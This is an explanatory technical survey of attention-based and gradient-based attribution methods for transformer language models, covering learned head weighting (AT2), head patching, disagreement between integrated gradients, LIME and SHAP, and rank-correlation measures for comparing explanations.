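In an earlier study, average attention had identified influential text well for some language models and badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry responded in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* by learning how much each head should count. They call the method AT2. It scores a piece of text s as

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × aₗₕ(s), summed over all layers l and heads h

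Here aₗₕ(s) is the attention from head h in layer l to s, summed over the tokens of s and averaged over the tokens of the response. Each head has its own coefficient θₗₕ, which is the same for every text. If all the coefficients are equal, the method reduces to average attention.

For example, suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to "21" and 0.1 to "the", while another gives 0.1 to "21" and 0.8 to "the". Average attention ranks "the" first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the heads have coefficients of 1 and 0.05, the weighted sum ranks "21" first, by 0.605 to 0.14.

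Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients as follows:

1. Have the language model respond to a prompt, and select a sentence from the response.
2. Remove each token of the source text with a probability of one half, by blocking all attention to it. Record the new probability of the selected sentence.
3. Add up the scores of the tokens that remain, and use the sum as a prediction of that probability.
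4. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measurements, after converting each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)).

They used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times but only has to be done once. Scoring a new response then needs no removals and took less than half as long as a single run of Llama-3.1-8B. The main alternative in their tests, which resembles LIME, fits a separate linear model to every response, using 32 to 256 removals each time.

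They evaluated the scores with two measures. The top-k drop removes the k highest-scoring pieces of text and records how much less probable the original response becomes:

top-k drop = log p(response | full text) − log p(response | text without the top k pieces)

They set k to 5. If removing the top five pieces lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the log probability drops by log 10, or about 2.3. This measure reflects only whether a method finds the most important pieces.

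The linear datamodeling score tests the rest of the ranking. Researchers remove random sets of text, add up the scores of the pieces that remain each time, and compute Spearman's correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. Suppose pieces A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1. The response should be most probable when A and B remain, less probable with A and C, and least probable with B and C. If the measured probabilities follow that order, the correlation is 1. This is also a rank correlation, but it compares an explanation with the model's behaviour rather than with another explanation.

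Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which summarised news articles and answered questions from documents. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, tracing its answers back to its intermediate reasoning. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients on the two measures, and did about as well as the separate linear models that used many removals per response. It still worked on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. In the football example, average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

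Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained on the task itself, and those learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences. In one test, each question came with several passages, most of them irrelevant. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers more than selecting passages by average attention.

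Because AT2 adds up separate scores, it cannot represent interactions between tokens, as in the review with both "awful" and "dreadful". Attention also reflects everything the model might write next. If "cat" has probability 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to words relevant to both, even though it writes only one. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, found AT2 less accurate than their own method at tracing responses to passages in long contexts, possibly because the useful heads vary by task and attention spreads across competing passages.

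### Choosing heads by patching

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, select attention heads by intervening inside a model during extractive question answering, in which the answer consists of words from a supplied text. They prepared texts for 1,000 factual questions and changed the answer in each, for example placing the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle. A model that answers "New York" must be using the text rather than its memory.

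They then ran the model on this text and on a corrupted version with an unrelated subject and answer. Using a technique called patching, they copied the activity of selected heads from the corrupted run into the original run and measured the probability of the original answer. Patching about ten heads together reduced that probability to below 0.05 on average.

In each model, one of these heads concentrated its attention on the words of the answer. The attribution method, AttnAttrib, uses only this head. For each token of the response, it finds the sentence where the head's attention peaks, then returns the sentences with the highest peaks. On several sets of real questions, the method identified the source of the answer better than gradients, sentence similarity or asking the model to cite its source.

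*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) applies a similar approach to documents that contain images. It selects eight heads by patching on 90 examples, and it outperformed asking the model for its sources on every model tested. The four best heads for text and the four best for images shared at most one head. Heads selected for one kind of material may therefore not work for a very different kind, even though AT2's coefficients transferred well between text datasets.

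However, a head can attend to an answer in the text even when the model does not use that answer. Basu and colleagues built a second set of questions for which the model ignored the text and answered from memory. The head they used for attribution still attended strongly to the altered answer in the text. A heatmap of this head would highlight words that did not determine the response.

They then increased the attention to those words in the layers that mattered most for using the text. The model switched to the text's answer on 92% of the questions. More attention to these words could therefore change the answer, but the model's original attention to them had been too weak.

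### Changing attention in large language models

Dangal and Shakya intervened much more broadly. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence, so they increased attention to all such tokens by adding a constant to their attention scores before the softmax, in every layer and head. The largest constant they tried raised attention to these tokens at a distance of five positions by 16% to 24%. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

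The models' predictions mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely reflects a model's behavior rather than causing it. They argue that these tokens help through the information in their hidden states. Inserting new commas at clause boundaries made predictions more robust in most of their models, but increasing attention to existing tokens did not help.

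Their results don't fully support the general conclusion. The increase in attention was modest, and they verified it only at a distance of five tokens. Changing every head at once could also have helped in some heads and hurt in others. Basu and colleagues changed attention to particular words in selected layers, and the model's behaviour usually changed accordingly.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that models whose attention declines faster with distance are no worse at retrieving facts, but their main comparison is evidence against this. Attention declined faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and at a distance of 80 tokens LLaMA ranked the correct name above three alternatives in 58.5% of trials, compared with 84% for OPT. Both models were more accurate at longer distances, which is better evidence for their view, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

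*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. This is evidence against using average attention as a guide to influence, but the comparison used only 36 matched cases and averaged the heads of a single layer. Some individual heads might have been better guides.

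### What a learned score can tell a user

AT2's results support the claim that deleting one sentence would lower the response's probability more than deleting another. This may be enough for someone who wants to know which passage of a document an answer depends on. But the results do not show that ordinary attention heatmaps are faithful. On Phi-3.5-mini, the same attention weights gave poor scores when every head counted equally, so the improvement came from the coefficients, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues had fitted to the results of removing text.

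The evaluation also resembles the training, because both measure the effect of removing text, though on different examples. The training removes tokens by blocking attention to them, so attention weights should contain some information about the effect of doing so. Good results on these measures provide less evidence about the effects of other changes, such as what the model would write if a sentence were changed to mean something different rather than removed.

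A large coefficient shows that a head's weights help to predict what happens when text is removed, not that the head causes the response. Interventions on heads provide more direct evidence, but they can miss redundant heads. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out, if two heads do the same job, disabling either one may change little, so both can seem unimportant.

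Users can check the score for a single important answer by deleting the highlighted sentence and running the model once more. If the answer stays the same, the model may have relied on its memory or on another passage that supports the answer.

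## Why do explanations of the same transformer prediction disagree?

Users who distrust attention weights can turn to methods built for scoring tokens, such as integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, but on a transformer these methods often rank the same tokens in nearly unrelated orders. Some of this disagreement is error, but some is legitimate because the methods measure different quantities, which differ more in some models than in others.

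### The same methods on two models

Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two are approximations of SHAP that build on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. The researchers applied these methods to two kinds of model, the BiLSTM classifier that Jain and Wallace had used and DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT. As the attention explanation, they used the BiLSTM's raw weights and DistilBERT's attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices across layers.

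The sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, contain single texts. The other three contain pairs of texts. MNLI and SNLI are for inference, and in Quora the model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Neely and colleagues trained each model three times per dataset with different random seeds, and explained 500 test examples for each trained model. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau, with the BiLSTM before the slash and DistilBERT after it.

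| Methods compared | SST-2 | IMDb | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 / 0.05 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.06 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 / 0.04 | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.33 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.48 | 0.65 / 0.39 | 0.74 / 0.47 |
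| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.01 / 0.06 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.09 / 0.23 |

On SST-2, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT put 93% of token pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM, but only 52% for DistilBERT. For DistilBERT, the standard deviation of Kendall's τ across texts is 0.19, close to the value of about 0.17 expected for unrelated rankings of 19 tokens. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP agree no better, although both are meant to approximate the same Shapley values.

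*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, averaged the correlations over all five datasets, leaving out the two pairs in which one method builds on the other. The attribution methods had a mean tau of 0.43 with each other on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Their mean tau with attention was nearly the same on both models, at 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. Attention was the outlier among the methods Jain and Wallace tested on BiLSTMs, but it isn't on DistilBERT, because the attribution methods there agree even less with one another than with attention.

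The gap between the models is also very large for sentiment tasks and much smaller for tasks on pairs of texts, where explanations of the BiLSTM's predictions already agree less. On SNLI, for example, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT correlate at only 0.25 on the BiLSTM.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists how often they encounter conflicting explanations. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

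Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share of the top k that they also put in the same position. If one method's top three words are "awful", "slow" and "plot" and another's are "slow", "awful" and "film", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

They then compared six attribution methods on several kinds of model. For text, they used an LSTM that sorts news into four topics, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so explanations can disagree strongly even when the model is not a transformer. The highest feature agreement they mention was 0.61, between gradients and input times gradient.

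In a further study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. A third of their reasons for relying on one explanation over another concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation fitted their intuition. They chose KernelSHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP, in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option, and input times gradient in 7%.

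Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were. Relying on intuition is risky because it favors explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model.

### Two correct rankings in opposite orders

Two methods can disagree completely without either being wrong. Suppose that a review contains the words "awful", "dreadful" and "slow", and that a model computes the evidence for a negative label as

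f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.4x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if "awful", "dreadful" and "slow", respectively, are present, and 0 otherwise. "Awful" and "dreadful" contribute a total of 1 whether one or both are present. "Slow" adds 0.4 when present, regardless of the other words. With all three words present, f is 1.4.

The gradient for "awful" is 1 − x₂, which is 0 because "dreadful" is present. Likewise, the gradient for "dreadful" is 0 because "awful" is present. The gradient for "slow" is 0.4. Leave-one-out gives the same scores, since deleting "awful" or "dreadful" leaves f at 1.4 and deleting "slow" lowers it to 1.0.

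Integrated gradients starts from a baseline of zeros and raises all three inputs together. When they reach the value a, the gradient for "awful" is 1 − a, which averages ½ along the path. The Shapley value for "awful" is also ½, because adding the word contributes 1 if "dreadful" has not yet been added and 0 if it has, and the two orders are equally common.

| Method | "awful" | "dreadful" | "slow" |
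|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

"Slow" comes first in two of the rankings and last in the other two, yet each ranking is correct for what its method measures. Leave-one-out shows that cutting "slow" would soften the review more than cutting any other single word. But a score of zero for "awful" and "dreadful" would mislead someone who wants to know where the total of 1.4 came from, because together those words account for 1.0 of it.

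The methods disagree only because of the term x₁x₂, which makes the effect of one word depend on another. Without that term, f would be x₁ + x₂ + 0.4x₃, and all four methods would give 1, 1 and 0.4. In any linear model, leave-one-out, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values and gradients multiplied by the distance from the baseline all give the same scores if they share a baseline. How much they disagree therefore depends on the model as well as on the methods.

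### Baselines, deletions and sampling

Integrated gradients alone can produce both rankings, depending on the baseline. If the baseline already contains "dreadful", as in (0, 1, 0), the gradient for "awful" is 0 along the whole line from baseline to input. The scores become 0, 0 and 0.4, the same as for leave-one-out. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a baseline of zeros with an average input changed the sign of most scores.

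For LIME, the corresponding choice is how to delete words. Suppose each copy of the review keeps each word independently with probability p. A linear model fitted to many copies gives "awful" and "dreadful" a score of 1 − p each, because each word matters only in copies that lack the other. With p = 0.5 the three scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and with p = 0.7 they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. LIME also gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, which shifts the scores in the same direction as raising p.

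SHAP can replace absent words with baseline values, or average over the values that typically occur with the remaining words. Sarpong and Commey point out that these rules agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, and words in a sentence are not.

Two explanations can also disagree when both are based on Shapley values, because those values can divide up different quantities. Neely and colleagues cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flow gives Shapley values, but these divide up the flow through the attention weights rather than the model's output. On DistilBERT, Kendall's tau between attention flow and either Grad-SHAP or Deep-SHAP ranged from 0.02 to 0.23.

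Most implementations also approximate their scores from a limited number of samples. If the Shapley values in the example were estimated from 25 random orders, "slow" would always score exactly 0.4, but the scores for "awful" and "dreadful" would depend on how often each came before the other. In about 23% of such estimates, one of the two would fall below "slow". Sampling changes the ranking more easily in long texts because many tokens have nearly equal scores.

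But sampling error can't fully explain the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. For the reoffending model, which has only seven inputs, they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations. The methods still disagreed, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.

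### Systematic preferences for words and positions

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that disagreement between explanations has a pattern, so it is not only noise. They trained DistilBERT on an inference task, applied six attribution methods, and looked at the four highest-scoring tokens for each text. For both integrated gradients and input times gradient, about 10% of these tokens were punctuation marks, a larger share than for LIME, SHAP or plain gradients.

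The pattern was clearest in noun phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Among 1,963 phrases that several methods had picked out, the plain gradient selected the noun 1,951 times. In 899 of those cases, input times gradient selected the determiner, so the two methods picked different words in the same phrase.

Kamp and colleagues suggest comparing methods by phrase instead of by token. They let the number of selected tokens vary from text to text and scored the agreement between pairs of methods from 0.5 (no overlap) to 1. Average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. But two methods are more likely to select the same phrase by chance than the same token. When the researchers shuffled each method's scores and compared the result with the original, agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The advantage over chance is about 0.03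 in both cases, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the easier comparison.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether explanation methods systematically give higher scores to certain token positions when no token should matter. They trained BERT and a more recent version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so the models had nothing to learn and performed at chance. For each method, the researchers recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in each sequence and measured how far the distribution of these positions was from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1.

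For BERT, plain gradients scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on this scale in three such datasets, and integrated gradients scored between 0.11 and 0.23. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the datasets and the same amount on the third, but a stronger bias towards particular tokens on all three. In a real task, detecting statements about causes, BERT's explanations were slightly biased towards the last of three sentences, even though the texts included every possible order.

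These preferences need not be errors. A network trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function could be more sensitive to the first position. But the methods had different preferences on the same trained models, so part of the pattern must come from what each method measures or how it approximates that quantity.

### What explains the gap between transformers and BiLSTMs?

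The methods are defined the same way for both models, so their definitions alone can't explain why they agree so much less on DistilBERT. A mismatch in what the methods were explaining can't account for it either. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both used padding tokens as the baseline, and the scores from each are meant to sum to the same change in output, but the two methods divided that change among the tokens of SST-2 sentences in almost unrelated ways.

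Approximation error probably explains some of the gap. Grad-SHAP estimates the average gradient from randomly chosen points between the baseline and the input, so with the same baseline and enough samples it should nearly match integrated gradients. On SST-2, the two correlate at 0.97 for the BiLSTM but only 0.50 for DistilBERT, probably because DistilBERT's gradients vary more between the baseline and the input, which makes an estimate from a limited sample less accurate. But even at 0.50, the two methods' results have a good deal in common, and DeepLIFT's share almost none of it.

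Interactions between words may also cause disagreement. In an inference task, a word in the premise may matter only because of a word in the hypothesis, much as "awful" matters only if "dreadful" is absent. On the BiLSTM, average agreement among explanation methods, including attention, was 0.42 for single texts and 0.23 for pairs. This fits the explanation, although the BiLSTM for pairs also has a more complicated output layer. If DistilBERT combines words in more complex ways than the BiLSTM even when it classifies a single sentence, its explanations would diverge there too, but nobody in these studies measured whether it does.

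Another reason depth might matter is "gradient shattering", which Sarpong and Commey describe as the gradients of deep networks changing so abruptly from one input to the next that they resemble noise. DistilBERT has six layers, compared with one in the BiLSTM. Krishna and colleagues conjecture more broadly that disagreement grows with model complexity. Their evidence comes from two datasets of personal records, on which methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression.

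DistilBERT also differs from the BiLSTM in its size (67 million trained parameters against 13 million), its pre-training on other text, and the way it splits words into pieces. Neely and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so their experiment shows that the gap exists but not what causes it. The studies of word and position preferences can't identify the cause either, because they included no BiLSTM.

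### What completeness does not guarantee

Some participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues preferred methods with better theoretical foundations. Integrated gradients and SHAP, for example, satisfy completeness, which means their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that completeness does not make the scores a reliable guide to how the model behaves near the input.

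Their theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to choose between two descriptions of the model. For instance, the output might rise or fall as one input increases slightly. Any rule for choosing has two success rates:

- its specificity, the probability of accepting the first description when it is true
- its sensitivity, the probability of choosing the second description when that one is true

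Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case of each over all the models that fit the description. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

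The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave as described within this range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

Attribution methods that satisfy completeness can give the same score to models that respond differently to small changes in the input. Suppose there is one input, with value 1 and baseline 0. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires both scores to be 1. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The scores are the same because a function's shape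 far from the input can offset any behaviour nearby. The gradients at the input, 1 and −2, distinguish the two models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can always reveal whether an output is sensitive to an input if the changes are small enough.

They also ran experiments, because a worst-case result might not apply to ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each tabular and image dataset, then tested whether the scores indicated which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did better than that on images.

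The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores of one method. It does not compare methods, so it doesn't prove that disagreement between them is unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey claim when citing this work. Two complete methods could agree perfectly and both be uninformative about small changes. The theorem also doesn't cover deleting a token if deletion means replacing it with the baseline, because the baseline then lies within the range of changes. The scores can still mislead in that case, as when integrated gradients gives "awful" 0.5 although deleting it changes nothing.

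Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then, where possible, running the model repeatedly on the relevant changes.

### Stating the question before comparing answers

Two proposals from 2026 would make researchers say what their scores measure before they compare them. Sarpong and Commey offer a checklist of ten items, which include the output being explained, the unit that receives a score, the baseline, the meaning of "absent", and the number of samples. They also suggest steps for investigating a disagreement:

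1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or pieces of words.
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for absent inputs.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of these points.

Measuring the approximation error would be especially useful for DistilBERT. If the correlation between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP rose towards 1 with more samples, their current disagreement would be weak evidence about the model.

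The worked example suggests that disagreement between methods with different settings can reflect the model, and not just the settings, as Sarpong and Commey claim. Gradients and integrated gradients disagree about the three words only because "awful" and "dreadful" overlap in the model. A user who knows what each method measures can learn about the model from such a disagreement.

### Explaining generated text

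A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a language model that writes an answer makes one per token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score for such a model has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things:

- the number being explained, such as a probability or its logarithm
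- what stays fixed while the method varies the input
- the output being explained, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process that generates the text
- which parts of the input can receive a score

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" do much to help the model predict "noir", because they make an adjective likely, but the English word that "noir" translates is "black". To find that source word, a researcher can keep the French words fixed and score only the words in the prompt.

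Nguyen measured how much these choices matter by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, on 120 factual questions. When every token could receive a score, the model's earlier output got 29% of the total, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and tokens that format the conversation the remaining 36%. Restricting the scores to the prompt also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56%.

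Changing the number being explained had a similar effect. Rankings for a predicted token's probability and for the logarithm of that probability correlated at only 0.47. Gradients at a single point give the same ranking for both, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which rescales every input token's score equally. But integrated gradients adds up gradients along a line on which p changes, so using the logarithm gives more weight to the points where the predicted token is improbable.

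A model's internal workings can remove a method's guarantees. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the choice of sub-networks changes in jumps that gradients do not capture. With 200 steps, the scores typically failed to account for 47% of the change in output. Freezing the choice of sub-networks reduced this to 17%. The unfrozen scores are therefore not complete, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them as it stands. They still have some use, since deleting tokens in order of score affected the prediction more than deleting them at random for 91% of the targets.

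All of Nguyen's measurements come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages may differ for longer texts or other methods. Still, if a summary contains an invented fact and a heatmap over the whole input highlights the words the model had just written, a reader might conclude that the source document played no part, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To find out whether a sentence in the document prompted the invention, the researcher has to keep the summary written so far fixed and score only the document.

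## What does a low rank correlation between two explanations show?

A low Kendall's tau shows that two explanations order many pairs of tokens differently. If there is one correct ranking, at least one of the explanations is wrong about each of those pairs. But tau doesn't show which explanation is wrong, or whether the tokens matter to the prediction. Researchers still began to use correlation with other methods as a test of faithfulness after 2019.

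### How the comparison spread

After Jain and Wallace used weak correlations to argue against attention as an explanation, other researchers over the next few years used stronger correlations to argue for their own methods. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs with a penalty on similar hidden states and reported that it raised the correlation between attention and gradients by 65% on average. The correlation with integrated gradients mostly rose too, for example from 0.40 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews. They counted this as evidence of faithfulness, along with the results of tests in which they removed hidden states and shuffled attention weights.

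Abnar and Zuidema relied more heavily on correlation. They compared attention rollout and attention flow with gradients and with "blank-out". Blank-out replaces one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and measures the change in the probability of the correct class. The table gives mean Spearman correlations for 2,000 sentences from their verb-number task.

| Scores | With blank-out | With gradients |
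|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow did better than raw attention from the last layer, but raw attention from the first layer did about as well as rollout. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods only with gradients. The last-layer correlations were just 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which proposes a rival method, objects that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark whose relevance scores are independent of the network.

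Meister and colleagues found that sparser attention correlated less with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They suggested on that basis that sparsity might make attention less faithful, but conceded that neither measure is ground truth. *GlobEnc* (2022) calls its own transformer scores faithful after comparing them with gradient-based ones. Neely and colleagues named this practice of judging one explanation by its agreement with another "agreement as evaluation" and recommended that researchers stop using it for attention.

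### Most pairs involve unimportant words

Suppose two methods put the same k tokens at the top, in the same order, and rank the other n − k tokens independently. The pairs then contribute to tau as follows:

- The k(k − 1)/2 pairs within the top k are all in the same order.
- The k(n − k) pairs that combine a top token with a lower one are also all in the same order.
- The pairs among the lower tokens are equally likely to be in the same or opposite order, so on average they contribute nothing.

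Dividing the matching pairs by all n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives

expected τ = k(2n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If two methods agree perfectly on the top two words of a 20-token sentence but order the rest at random, the expected Kendall's tau is only 0.19, and about 8% of such sentences would have a negative tau. If they agree in the same way on the top five words of a 179-token film review, the expected tau is 0.06.

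Tau can also be high when the most important words are in the wrong order. Reversing the top three of 20 tokens changes the order of only three of the 190 pairs and leaves tau at 0.97. Moving the most important word to the bottom leaves tau at 0.80 for 20 tokens and at 0.98 for a 179-token review.

The 2019 correlations can therefore be interpreted in more than one way. On SST, where sentences average 19 tokens, Jain and Wallace found a tau of 0.38 to 0.40 between attention and gradients. Two rankings that agreed perfectly on the top four words and were unrelated on the rest would have a tau of 0.39. Even their lowest result, 0.08 on 20 Newsgroups, is about what perfect agreement on only the top five of 115 words would produce. The same values could also come from slight agreement across the other words and none on the top words.

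In an SST-2 example from Neely and colleagues, almost all the explanations of DistilBERT's prediction for one sentence highlighted the word "technically", and the heatmaps looked similar, but the average tau was 0.01. However, unimportant words do not explain all the disagreement on this dataset. If two explanations agreed on the top word and ordered the others at random, the expected tau would be 2/n for a sentence of n tokens, or about 0.07 even for 30 tokens. The average tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.05, so they must often have disagreed about the top word too, unless they tended to reverse the order of the others.

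Mohankumar and colleagues rejected tau because the order of low-ranking words adds noise, and instead used Pearson correlation, which takes the sizes of the scores into account. Their results for ordinary LSTMs and Jain and Wallace's for BiLSTMs both compare attention with gradients, but the models differ, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable.

| Dataset | Tau (Jain and Wallace) | Pearson (Mohankumar and colleagues) |
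|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.72 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.71 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The contrast between the two measures on 20 Newsgroups suggests that attention and gradients gave large scores to some of the same words but ranked the rest differently. Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness to tau, because one word with a very large score in both explanations can bring it close to 1 even if the other words' scores differ. On bAbI 2 both measures are low, so noise among unimportant words is less likely to be the reason for the low tau there.

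Other measures can't be interpreted without a reference point. In *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021), attention weights and importance scores in image models had a tau of about 0.05 but a cosine similarity above 0.7. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so a value above 0.7 doesn't by itself show strong agreement.

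Sparse attention creates a further problem, because many weights are exactly zero and therefore tied. Meister and colleagues used tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Kendall's tau-b is (C − D)/√((N − T₁)(N − T₂)), where C and D count the pairs of words that the two rankings put in the same and opposite order, N counts all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ count the pairs tied in each ranking. If 15 of 20 attention weights are zero, 105 of the 190 pairs are tied. A gradient ranking without ties that agrees on the other 85 pairs then has a tau-b of only √(85/190) ≈ 0.67. With 18 zeros, the maximum is 0.44. Some of the fall in correlation that Meister and colleagues found could therefore come from the way ties limit tau-b. This is consistent with Neely and Schouten's earlier result that agreement for one type of attention was much higher among words with non-zero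 weights.

### Measures that emphasise the top of the list

The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, so a useful measure should give those features more weight. The simplest such measure is top-k overlap, the share of the top k tokens that two explanations have in common. Weighted tau compares all pairs of tokens but counts pairs with highly ranked tokens more. One version weights the pair of tokens ranked r and s by 1/r + 1/s.

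Rank-biased overlap (RBO) looks at the overlap at every depth. With A_d as the share of tokens that the two top-d lists have in common, *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) gives the formula

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the first few positions. The next table shows these measures for 20 tokens. The RBO sum continues past the last token so that identical rankings score 1.

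| Measure | Same top two, rest random | Unrelated rankings | Top three reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.19 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Weighted tau | 0.48 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

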